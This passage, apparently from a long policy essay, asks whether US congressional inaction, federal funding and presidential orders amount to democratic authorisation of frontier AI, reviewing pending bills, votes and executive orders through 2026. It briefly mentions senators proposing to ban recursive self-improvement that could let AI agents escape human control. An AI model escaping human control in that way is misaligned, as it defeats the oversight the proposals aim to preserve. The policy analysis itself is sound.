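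Scalia answered that the Constitution makes laws hard to pass, so nobody can say with any assurance which of these a failure to act represents:

1. approval of the status quo
2. inability to agree on how to change it
3. unawareness of it
4. indifference to it
5. political cowardice

The critic's argument depends on the first of these explanations. No single explanation will fit all 535 voting members of Congress, but the record since 2023 supports some explanations much better than others.

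### Evidence of approval

The best evidence that Congress's silence meant approval comes from Speaker Mike Johnson, who controlled the House schedule. In September 2026, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that their companies' products could threaten humanity's existence. Johnson replied that the warnings were overstated and that the companies "can self-police, they can self-regulate". He also ruled out a moratorium on developing AI, arguing that the United States would lose its edge over China. He had plainly considered whether to stop the companies and decided against it. His refusal had some democratic backing, because he owed his position to a majority of the House, which could remove him. But he was giving his own view, and the House did not vote on it.

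Congress has also passed laws to promote AI. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act became law in January 2021 as part of a defence bill, after both chambers overrode Trump's veto, which was unrelated to AI. Those who voted for it wanted the United States to lead the world in AI research, and they directed federal agencies to support that goal. They did not consider whether private companies should train ever more capable models, and they voted nearly two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

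The most lopsided vote on AI regulation went against the industry. In May 2025 the House voted 215 to 214 to pass a budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Lawyers call it preemption when federal law displaces state law. Republicans put the clause in a budget bill because such bills don't need 60 votes in the Senate. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it.

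The vote passes most of the tests of a democratic decision. Senators answered a stated question, voters could hold them to account for it, and a later Congress could change the answer. As for binding effect, the clause never became law, so the states stayed free to regulate. But senators were voting on whether to restrict state regulation, not on whether companies should build frontier AI. The margin also exaggerates how strongly senators felt. Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it after a compromise over its terms collapsed.

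Republican leaders tried again that autumn to block state AI laws, this time through the annual defence bill. They then left the measure out, as *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* reported, and in December the president turned to an executive order instead. Congress may have approved of leaving the companies alone, but it twice passed up the chance to make the states do the same.

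### What the main bills would do

Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026 (Bullis, *Congress wrestles with AI development*, 2026). Many cover narrower subjects than frontier AI. In January, for example, the Senate passed a bill letting victims of sexually explicit deepfakes sue (Steptoe, *Federal AI Legislative Tracker*, 2026). By 4 December 2026, Congress had enacted none of the main proposals on frontier models, which are listed in the table below.

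| Proposal | Stage | Effect on building frontier AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley, Blumenthal) | Introduced September 2025 | Conditions release: government tests the model first |
| Great American AI Act (Obernolte, Trahan) | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Conditions building: safety plans, audits, incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte, Trahan) | Introduced July 2026; Trahan summarised a revised version on 19 November | Conditions building; officials could suspend it in an emergency |
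| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu, Moran) | Introduced July 2026 | Conditions building: developers must be able to shut models down |
| Senate duty-of-care bill (Thune, Cruz, Klobuchar) | In negotiation in September 2026, without a published text | Conditions building; officials could block a release |
| SAFE AI Act (Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer) | Outline 19 November 2026, draft text 2 December | Conditions building; officials could stop a dangerous model |
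| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Introduced by early December 2026 | Forbids release without government approval |

Each of these bills would permit companies to build frontier AI only as long as they meet stated duties. None would require companies to build it or impose a general ban on training it. If one passed, a critic could for the first time point to a federal statute that sets the terms on which companies may build.

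Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that the programme would be compulsory for any developer whose systems cross a threshold of computing power, and that models would be tested before they go on the market. So a company could still train whatever it liked. A year later the two senators asked congressional leaders to hold a vote. They wrote that industry's own evaluations were not enough and that Congress "cannot delay legislating to address frontier AI risks much longer", according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

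The Great American AI Act came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their 269-page draft would have made developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue publish safety frameworks and submit to outside audits twice a year, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. In exchange, it would have displaced, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the FRONTIER Act of July keeps the core of that draft but drops its sections on the workforce, cybersecurity and research, and limits preemption to three functions.

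The FRONTIER Act would apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the starting threshold in Stop AI's proposed ban. According to Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), larger companies would have more duties. Every developer of such a model would have to publish a report on it before or at release and report serious safety incidents. Companies that had also taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years would have to write, publish and follow a safety framework and be audited yearly. The largest, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion, would also have to hire an outside organisation licensed by the Commerce Department to keep checking whether their precautions were good enough.

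None of them would need a licence to start training. But the secretary of commerce could suspend a model's development after finding in writing that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and the secretary could renew it only by making a new finding. A catastrophic risk is roughly a foreseeable risk that, in a single incident, a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of damage.

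The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced, also defines precautions as acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. If a model had a one in 1,000 chance of causing $2 billion of damage, its expected harm would be $2 million, and if that were its only catastrophic risk, any greater expected benefit would make it acceptable. Kaufmyn would use very different numbers. If she thought a model had a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, the expected harm would be more than 80 million deaths. The bill leaves the judgement to outside assessors, but members who voted for this definition would still be deciding that companies may take catastrophic risks when the expected benefits are large enough. That decision would be much closer to what Stop AI disputes than anything Congress has voted on so far.

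The official in charge could raise the bill's 10^26 threshold but not lower it, so the bill would not cover a company that found a way to train an equally dangerous model with less computation.

On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The biggest change concerns state law. The July bill would have barred states from imposing new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on developers over catastrophic risk. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the revised version does not displace stronger state laws, and they call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

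On the same day, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined their SAFE AI Act, and on 2 December they published a draft of the text. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists compulsory safety frameworks and incident reports, fines, and emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. States could set stricter rules. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes furthest. It would require companies to get the government's approval before releasing an advanced model, roughly as drug companies have had to do for medicines since 1962.

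The AI Kill Switch Act is narrower. It would require developers to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their most advanced systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026).

In the Senate, majority leader John Thune, Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were negotiating a bill of their own in September. It would give developers a duty of care, requiring them to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and would let the government block the release of certain models judged unsafe. Companies could challenge a block in federal court. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary might also be able to demand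 proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps. The draft would also override state AI laws. Thune thought the bill was the right approach but told reporters they would have to see "if it gets any traction".

### Evidence that Congress could not agree

In September 2023, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held a closed forum where he asked technology executives, researchers and campaigners whether government should play a role in regulating AI. By his account, everyone raised a hand. It was easy to agree because the question didn't specify what the government should do.

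Suppose 70 senators want a federal law on frontier AI, but 40 of them will vote only for one that overrides state laws and the other 30 only for one that doesn't. Neither version would get a simple majority, let alone the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster, even though 70 senators want a law.

The fight over the Great American AI Act was similar. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called preemption of state laws a "generational mistake". The Alliance for Secure AI praised the bill's attention to catastrophic risk but opposed its preemption clause. NetChoice, which represents technology companies, broadly supported the bill but objected to what it called an aggressive auditing regime. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported opposition from industry, civil society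 and labour. Even LawAI, a legal research institute that judged the draft the best federal attempt so far, concluded in its commentary that Congress should not pass it as written.

Senators were also divided over who should check the models. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. Tillis wanted the industry to work out how to regulate itself first, and Congress could then write some of those rules into law. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted strong federal standards and independent testing. Cruz said the question was whether there would be bipartisan agreement, and John Barrasso, the Republican whip, saw no solution that was ready for a vote.

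Inability to agree has the most support of Scalia's five explanations. But it doesn't explain everything, because leaders can use disagreement as a reason not to hold the vote that would measure it. The sponsors of the Hawley-Blumenthal bill never got the vote they asked for, so nobody knows how many senators would have backed it.

Dropping preemption may not break the deadlock either. It would remove the main objection of Carson and his allies, but the industry and many Republicans would lose what they hoped to gain from a federal law.

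### Unawareness, indifference and cowardice

By 2026 Congress was clearly aware of frontier AI. ARI (2026) and many other organisations told Senate leaders in a letter of 16 September that the most advanced systems pose "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity".

Legislators can still be unaware of the details. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican representative from Georgia, voted for the budget bill that contained the ten-year moratorium, and the bill passed by a single vote. She said afterwards that she had not known the moratorium was in it and would have voted no if she had. The groups that signed the September letter also complained that neither lawmakers nor the public have meaningful insight into what the companies' models can do. Members who know that companies are building these models but don't know what the models can do are in a poor position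 to approve them.

As for indifference, several senators told Roll Call that Republicans did not discuss AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch on 15 September, although the warnings from inside the labs were only days old. Johnson had signalled that the House would take no action on AI before its six-week recess, which was about to begin. The House did pass a bill on who pays for the electricity that data centres use, the day before Saxena published the count of stalled bills. Leaders seem to have found household electricity costs more urgent than AI regulation, or at least easier to legislate on.

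Other members cared a great deal, so indifference explains the party leaders' calendar better than it explains the conduct of Congress as a whole. When Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, helped to introduce the FRONTIER Act, he said, "This is a four-alarm fire" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) found lawmakers increasingly willing to regulate the development of AI.

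Cowardice is the hardest explanation to test, because no legislator admits to it and it looks like caution from the outside. Members did have reason to fear taking either side. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by AI investors and executives, planned to spend millions of dollars against Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law and then ran for Congress. On the other side, ARI ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. A leader who never schedules a vote protects members from both kinds of pressure, because they don't have to go on record.

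### Questions that never come up

While Scalia was interested in why Congress leaves a question unanswered, the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz were interested in why some questions never come up at all. In "Two Faces of Power" (1962) they argued that people exercise power by winning votes and also by keeping awkward subjects off the agenda, so that only safe ones reach a vote. They imagined a professor who is unhappy with a university policy and plans to attack it at the next faculty meeting, but then says nothing, perhaps because he fears that his colleagues will think him disloyal. The minutes will show no disagreement. Bachrach and Baratz later called it a "nondecision" when people with power stifle a challenge before anyone has to decide on it.

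Matthew Crenson looked for nondecisions in *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971). He compared Gary and East Chicago, neighbouring steel towns in Indiana that both had very dirty air. East Chicago passed an air pollution law in 1949, but Gary did not pass one until 1962. Crenson attributed much of the delay to U.S. Steel, which had founded Gary and dominated its economy, whereas East Chicago had several large employers. People in Gary expected U.S. Steel to object, and for years that expectation kept them from pressing for a law, without the company having to campaign against one.

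Critics such as Raymond Wolfinger objected that researchers can hardly observe an event that did not happen, and that they may see suppression where most people had other concerns. Crenson's answer was his comparison with a second town, East Chicago, which gave him some idea of what Gary might have done without a dominant company.

Applying the theory to Congress means looking at what legislators were not discussing. The sponsors in the table disagree about who should test frontier models, who should audit the companies and which state laws should survive, but none of their bills would put to a vote whether companies should go on building more capable models at all. The companies have some influence over what Congress considers. In October 2026 Politico published a bill that Anthropic had drafted and was circulating among lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its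 ‘safety first’ approach*, wrote that it was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought that passing it could forestall stronger regulation later.

But Washington is not much like Gary. U.S. Steel benefited from nobody raising the subject, whereas Altman raised it himself in 2023 and employees of the leading labs raised it again in 2026. Another possible explanation for the lack of a vote on a ban is that few members of Congress want one. There is no second Congress for comparison, and the states are only a rough substitute.

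Under either explanation, a nondecision cannot support the critic's case. If powerful people kept the question off the agenda, they chose to prevent the public's representatives from answering it, and if hardly anyone in Congress thought to ask it, nobody made a choice.

### What senators said about their own silence

After the Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, their senators had to choose a majority leader, and some used the contest to talk about AI. On 19 November, John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to the two candidates, Schumer and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, complaining that "the U.S. Senate is acting too slowly" and warning, "Every day the Senate fails to act moves us closer to these potential dangers" (Office of Sen. Hickenlooper, 2026). He asked for a plan for regulation on the new leader's first day, suggested a select committee on AI, and wanted the Senate to consider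 banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make themselves more capable without people directing the work.

Van Hollen replied with a plan to move bipartisan safety bills through the Senate, including measures to require independent evaluation of the leading companies and make them liable for the risks they create. The plan would also set up a joint committee of Congress. He too wanted to prohibit recursive self-improvement that could let AI agents escape human control. The week before, he had told reporters that the Senate "moves like a glacier compared to the rushing stream" of AI risks. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026) also reports his view that Congress must act quickly so that the American people, not a handful of technology leaders, decide how companies develop AI.

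Both men described the Senate's silence as a failure to decide, not a policy it had chosen, and Van Hollen's last point makes sense only if the American people have not decided yet. Neither was neutral, though. Van Hollen wanted Schumer's job, so it was convenient to blame the slowness on Schumer, who had led Senate Democrats for years. A Republican who agreed with Johnson would probably have described the same record as restraint. Still, the ban on recursive self-improvement matters for the theory of nondecisions, because it would forbid one way of building frontier AI outright, and two senators had now put it on the agenda.

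Schumer won the private vote on 1 December by 38 to 12, according to Senate sources quoted in *The Senators Who Voted for Van Hollen Over Schumer* (Lee, 2026). This was not a vote against regulating AI, because Schumer's office had promised to make AI a top priority, and the two Van Hollen supporters Lee quotes, Peter Welch and Ed Markey, talked about change, a choice of leader and opposing the Trump administration.

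Hickenlooper wrote that Democrats could hold as many as 56 Senate seats in the new Congress. Even if all 56 senators backed the same bill, they would still need four Republicans to end a filibuster and 11 to override a veto. Any bill in the table that has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Whether silence after debate counts for more

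A critic can still argue that silence after three years of hearings means more than silence from a legislature that never noticed the issue. The Supreme Court reasoned this way in *Bob Jones University v. United States* (1983). In 1970 the Internal Revenue Service had decided that private schools that discriminated by race could no longer be exempt from tax. Over the next 12 years members of Congress introduced 13 bills to reverse the policy, and none got out of committee. The Court upheld the policy. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that inaction by Congress is not often a useful guide, but that it was significant in this case because Congress had known about the issue and debated it at length.

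An observer who has no idea which of Scalia's five explanations is right might give each a 20 per cent chance. If hearings and bills rule out unawareness and indifference, the remaining three rise to a third each. The debate therefore makes approval more likely, but the odds are still two to one against it. What members said then matters more than the fact that they debated, and most of those who spoke at length about frontier AI were trying to change the law.

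*Bob Jones* also differs from the AI case in a way that weakens the critic's argument. In *Bob Jones*, Congress left in place a policy that the tax authorities had adopted. Brennan's argument in *Johnson* likewise relied on Congress having left a ruling of the Court in place. In both cases an official body had already decided the question, so Congress's silence could count as agreement with that decision. No court or federal agency has ruled that companies may build frontier AI, so the critic has to treat Congress's silence as the decision itself as well as agreement with it.

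A vote on the question itself would be much better evidence than any amount of debate, but Congress has not held one. If a senator proposed Stop AI's ban as an amendment and it lost by 90 votes to 10, Congress would have considered banning frontier AI and declined, and the protesters would have to explain why breaking the law did not override that vote. If a bill to restrict AI companies had 59 supporters and failed on a filibuster, that would show that most senators wanted the restrictions but could not pass them.

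## Whether executive orders and public money amount to authorisation

Congress has passed no law restricting frontier AI, but it has funded AI research and chip factories, and presidents of both parties have promoted the industry. Critics of the protesters can therefore point to actions by elected officials as well as the absence of restrictions.

### The case that the United States did choose

In January 2021 Congress made it federal policy to keep the United States ahead in AI research. In July 2022 it voted $52.7 billion for the semiconductor industry, which makes the chips that AI runs on. In January 2025 President Biden ordered his departments to find federal land for "frontier AI data centers". By July 2025 the Defense Department had offered OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI up to $200 million each to develop prototypes of frontier AI for national security, and Congress had given the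 Energy Department money to start work on "self-improving" AI models for science.

President Trump has been the most enthusiastic. On 6 November 2026 he wrote that he was "100% in favour" of super intelligence, his preferred name for AI, and that only "foolish leadership" would refuse the riches it brings, according to The Express Tribune's *Trump declares full support for ‘super intelligence’* (2026).

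Officials from both parties issued these orders and approved this money openly over nearly six years, and voters could have punished them for it. This is a better argument for authorisation than the argument from silence, because somebody accountable had to vote for or sign each measure.

### Funding, promoting and authorising

A government can support a technology by funding research into it, by promoting the industry that sells it, or by authorising a particular system after considering its risks. The Vogtle reactors in Georgia received all three kinds of support, at different times and from different people. Federal laboratories had spent decades on reactor research. In February 2010 the Energy Department offered Vogtle's owners about $8.3 billion in loan guarantees, because the Obama administration wanted to revive nuclear power. The guarantees depended on the owners getting a licence,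 which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission granted two years later. If the commissioners had voted no, the research and the promised loans would not have made the reactors lawful.

The old Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and licensed reactors, and its critics thought it went easy on the industry. In 1974 Congress abolished it and gave the licensing to a separate commission. The government has plainly funded frontier AI research and promoted the industry, but the protesters' critic has to show that it also authorised the systems.

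### What the money bought

The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 authorised about $6.3 billion over five years, three quarters of it for the National Science Foundation. In federal budgeting, authorising money means setting an amount that a later spending law may provide, so the act itself provided no money. The word "authorise" in the act does not refer to permitting any AI system. The foundation has typically given its university AI institutes about $20 million each over five years, while Altman has said that training GPT-4 cost more than $100 million.

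The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which involved far more money, passed the Senate by 64 to 33 and the House by 243 to 187. It provided $39 billion in subsidies for chip factories, and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's AI chips, won up to $6.6 billion for plants in Arizona. The act also put AI first on a list of ten technologies that deserved more research. But legislators were worried mainly about depending on Taiwan and about a chip shortage that had idled American car plants, and Biden signed the act nearly four months before ChatGPT came out.

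A clause in the budget law of July 2025 comes closer to frontier AI. The law, from which the Senate had just removed the ban on state AI regulation, gave the Energy Department $150 million to prepare scientific data for AI and to "initiate seed efforts for self-improving artificial intelligence models for science and engineering". It does not define "self-improving". The drafters probably meant models that improve as laboratories feed them new results. If they meant models that design their own successors, Congress paid for a small start on something that Hickenlooper and Van Hollen wanted to ban 16 months later. The clause takes up less than a page of a long law about taxes, Medicaid and border security, which passed the Senate only because the vice president broke a tie. Greene had missed the ten-year ban on state AI regulation in the House version, so many members probably missed this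 clause too.

The Defense Department's contracts were purchases, capped at $200 million per company. When the department announced OpenAI's contract in June 2025, it initially committed only about $2 million. OpenAI had announced that spring that it was raising $40 billion from investors, so even the full contract would have equalled only 0.5 per cent of that sum.

The federal land programme also leaves construction to companies. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which enriched the uranium for the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. It then looked for private developers to build data centres and power plants there.

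The government is building AI for itself through the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025) requires the energy secretary to run a computing platform for science that draws on the national laboratories' supercomputers. The Energy Department had 120 days to catalogue suitable datasets, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Signs Order Launching 'Project Genesis' to Accelerate AI Science and Research*, and in December it announced more than $320 million of investment. Accountable officials decided to build this platform, so a protester who chained the gates of a national laboratory to stop it would be obstructing a public decision. That makes the charge against her much stronger than the charge against Kaufmyn.

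A vote on funding can decide whether something gets built. In the 1960s the government agreed to pay most of the cost of developing Boeing's supersonic airliner. On 24 March 1971 the Senate voted 51 to 46 against paying any more, and Boeing gave up the project. Senators on both sides knew that the aircraft would not fly without public money. Frontier AI doesn't depend on Congress in this way. If Congress cancelled every programme described above, OpenAI and Anthropic would lose a customer and some cheap land, but they would keep training models with their investors' money.

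The Supreme Court has also been careful about treating spending as approval. During the Second World War the government held Mitsuye Endo, an American citizen whose loyalty it did not question, in a camp for Japanese Americans. Its lawyers pointed out that Congress had funded the agency that ran the camps. In *Ex parte Endo* (1944) the Court ruled that the agency had to release her. Justice William Douglas wrote that Congress can approve a policy by paying for it, but the spending law "must plainly show a purpose to bestow the precise authority which is claimed". Endo's case concerned the government's power over a citizen, and OpenAI needs no such power to train a model. But the critic also infers approval from funding, and none of these laws plainly shows that Congress meant to approve frontier models.

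### What the presidents ordered

Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* explains that executive orders are directives from the president to executive branch officials. Most presidential acts on AI since 2023 therefore require nothing of the companies that build it.

| Act | What it asks for | Whom it binds | How to undo it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biden's order, 30 October 2023 | Reports on large training runs and safety tests, among many other things | Agencies, and developers of the largest models | Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 |
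| Trump's order, 23 January 2025 | A review of Biden's AI measures and a new plan | Agencies | A new order |
| AI Action Plan, 23 July 2025 | More than 90 recommended steps | Nobody directly | Agencies can drop it |
| Three orders, 23 July 2025 | AI exports, government AI without ideological bias, faster data centre permits | Agencies, and companies that sell to them | A new order |
| Genesis Mission, 24 November 2025 | A computing platform for science | The Energy Department | A new order, or Congress can cut the money |
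| Order on state laws, 11 December 2025 | Lawsuits and financial pressure against state AI laws | Agencies | A new order |
| Order on frontier models, 2 June 2026 | Voluntary reviews before release | Agencies | A new order |
| White House Accord, 29 September 2026 | Controls and audits on frontier models | Nobody legally | A company can stop complying |
| "Super Intelligence" order, 29 September 2026 | A new name for AI | Agencies | A new order |
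| Super Intelligence Force, October 2026 | Coordination of federal work on AI | The officials who lead it | The president can disband it |

Biden's order placed the strictest requirements on developers. Any company training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the run, how it protected the model from theft, and the results of its safety tests, but it could proceed without waiting for an answer. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, less than 15 months after Biden signed it, as the 2024 Republican platform had promised. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the June 2026 order calls Biden's AI policies "overreaching and harmful". An elected president certainly made a decision when he considered the rule and removed it, but he decided that companies need not report their training runs, which they had already been free to carry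 out under Biden.

The government asked the public what should go into the AI Action Plan and received more than 10,000 comments. It asked how to keep America ahead in AI, so people who wanted development to stop had to raise that themselves. The plan, titled *Winning the Race*, acknowledges that people don't understand the inner workings of frontier systems well. It recommends more research into them, and building faster while that research is done.

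The orders that accompanied the plan are purely promotional. HSToday's *Trump Signs Trio of AI-Focused Executive Orders* describes one that created a programme to sell American AI abroad. Helping a company find foreign customers implies some approval of it, but this is ordinary export promotion, which the government also provides to soybean farmers.

The December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), tried to clear away state AI rules on the grounds that leadership in AI will promote American security and "dominance across many domains". It told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. It told the Commerce Department to list the laws it found too burdensome and withhold some broadband money from the states that had them. The order did not cancel any state law itself. It told the president's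 advisers to draft a bill for Congress to do that, which would have been unnecessary if the order had been enough.

Trump nearly signed a stricter version of the June 2026 order on voluntary reviews. He called off the signing on 21 May because he disliked the text, saying "We're leading China, we're leading everybody", according to Newsday. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the requested period of access to a model before its release fell from 90 days in an earlier draft to up to 30 days in the signed order.

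Of all the orders, this one comes closest to having an official examine particular frontier models. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) makes the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of how good they are at hacking and cyber defence. But it gives no one, including the director, the power to decide whether a company may build a model. The order also ends with a standard clause stating that it creates no "right or benefit" that anyone can enforce against the government, so a company could not use it in court as proof of permission.

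The White House Accord deals with the risks more directly. Trump signed it with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train frontier models should:

- monitor each model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it does what its developers intend), including cyber, biological and chemical risks;
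- have an internal team check that this monitoring works;
- have an outside auditor check it as well;
- have independent board members oversee the results.

This looks much like conditional permission. The president considered the dangers of frontier models, and he and the companies agreed on the terms for building them. But the accord has no penalty for breaking those terms. Trump called it morally binding and said that companies should police themselves, and it creates no new regulatory requirements. If Meta dismissed its auditor, it would be as free to train models as before. CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) reports that Trump also called the document "almost like a constitution". The US Constitution took effect after elected conventions in nine states had ratified it, whereas six of the accord's seven signatures belong to the companies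 it is supposed to restrain.

On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". He had asked his Truth Social followers to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", and 65 per cent of more than 50,000 votes went to the first. The order cites no other consultation, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. It keeps the definition of AI already in federal law, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. That definition includes spam filters as well as the models that Stop AI fears, so it is hard to tell which risks Trump has accepted when he declares himself wholly in favour of super intelligence.

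The Super Intelligence Force might eventually give the public more of a hearing. Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* (2026) reports that it will handle the government's dealings with consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations as well as AI companies. But its four leaders report to the president and his chief of staff, and Trump has already set their goal, which is to make sure that America continues to lead the world.

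### When a president decides for the public

Americans elected Trump, and perhaps that is enough to count as authorisation. Voters make most democratic decisions by choosing people to decide for them. For example, elected politicians appointed the commissioners who licensed the Vogtle reactors, and an act of Congress gave those commissioners the task.

An official's act counts as the public's decision when voters can hold the official to account, the law gives the official the power to decide the question, and the official decides it. A presidential pardon qualifies even if most people hate it, because the Constitution gives the president the power to pardon. Trump was also the elected president when he posed at his Oval Office desk with tins of Goya beans in July 2020, but that was not a public decision to eat the beans, because the law does not give the president the power to decide what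 people eat.

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on a June 2026 national security memorandum describes delegation as a chain of command that runs from the voters, through the president they chose, to the soldier in the field. This describes well how soldiers come to use AI with public authority, but OpenAI's engineers are outside that chain because they answer to managers, who answer to a board.

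American courts have a well-known way of asking how much authority a president has. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him by 6 votes to 3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. No statute allowed the seizure, and Congress had considered and rejected such a power in 1947. Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the majority and wrote a separate opinion that sorted presidential acts into three categories:

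1. Congress has authorised the act, expressly or by implication. The president's power is then at its greatest.
2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. The president can rely only on his own constitutional powers, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight".
3. The act goes against what Congress wants. The president's power is then at its "lowest ebb".

Biden claimed the first kind of authority for his reporting rule, citing the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets presidents collect information from industry. Opponents doubted that Congress had meant the act to be used for AI. Genesis has a firmer basis, because Congress has long told the Energy Department to run laboratories and supercomputers. Trump has a weaker claim when his officials withhold broadband money over state AI laws. A state could argue that Congress never attached that condition, and that the Senate voted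 99 to 1 against a similar one.

Trump's general support for frontier AI belongs in Jackson's zone of twilight. Jackson thought that inertia or indifference in Congress may in practice "enable, if not invite" a president to act there on his own responsibility. This helps the critic, because on this reading Congress left the question open and the president answered it.

But Jackson was discussing whether a president may do something, such as seize a steel mill. OpenAI could train a model without Trump doing anything. He also had little power to stop it, because he would have needed a statute, as Just Security argued about permits. His approval therefore wasn't really permission, since he couldn't have refused it on his own.

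Trump does have some power over AI. His administration briefly kept foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, and he can ask Congress for a ban or threaten to veto one. He has used his influence in the industry's favour, so he bears much of the responsibility for the lack of federal limits. He also told reporters that the country would not be "putting on brakes", which is closer to an answer to the protesters' question than Congress has ever given.

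His policy therefore does fairly well on the first of the four tests of a democratic decision. It passes the second, because he won an election, and the fourth, because a successor could reverse it as quickly as he reversed Biden's. It fails the third because it doesn't require developers to build anything or give them a right to build, so OpenAI broke no order when it paused its training in September.

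In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that a federal agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it decides a matter of vast economic and political significance, in that case how the country generates its electricity. The rule limits what agencies may do to others, so it does not apply directly to a company acting on its own. But if officials need a clear statute before they can push power companies away from coal, it would be strange to accept a post on Truth Social as the nation's decision to build frontier AI.

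### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic shows how hard the executive branch will fight over AI when it has its own decision to make. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The department refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep untrustworthy suppliers out of military systems.

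A federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 on 25 September 2026, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In August, a court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law unconstitutionally punished the company for its speech.

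The two sides disagreed about who controls a model once the military is using it. The designation can cost Anthropic government business, but it doesn't forbid the company to train a more powerful Claude. The Pentagon had wanted fewer limits on the model it was buying. Amodei signed the accord with Trump four days after losing in the appeals court.

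## What the European Union and other parliaments decided

Elected politicians approved the European Union's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) in 2024. It sets conditions that companies must meet to sell their most capable models in Europe, and the EU can fine a company that breaks them up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. A company that breaks the White House Accord faces no penalty. Critics of the protesters have no clearer example than the Act of a democracy making a decision about frontier AI.

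### How the act became law

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws of this kind. Two other bodies must then agree on the same text: the European Parliament, whose members (MEPs) are directly elected, and the Council, where ministers represent the governments of the 27 member states.

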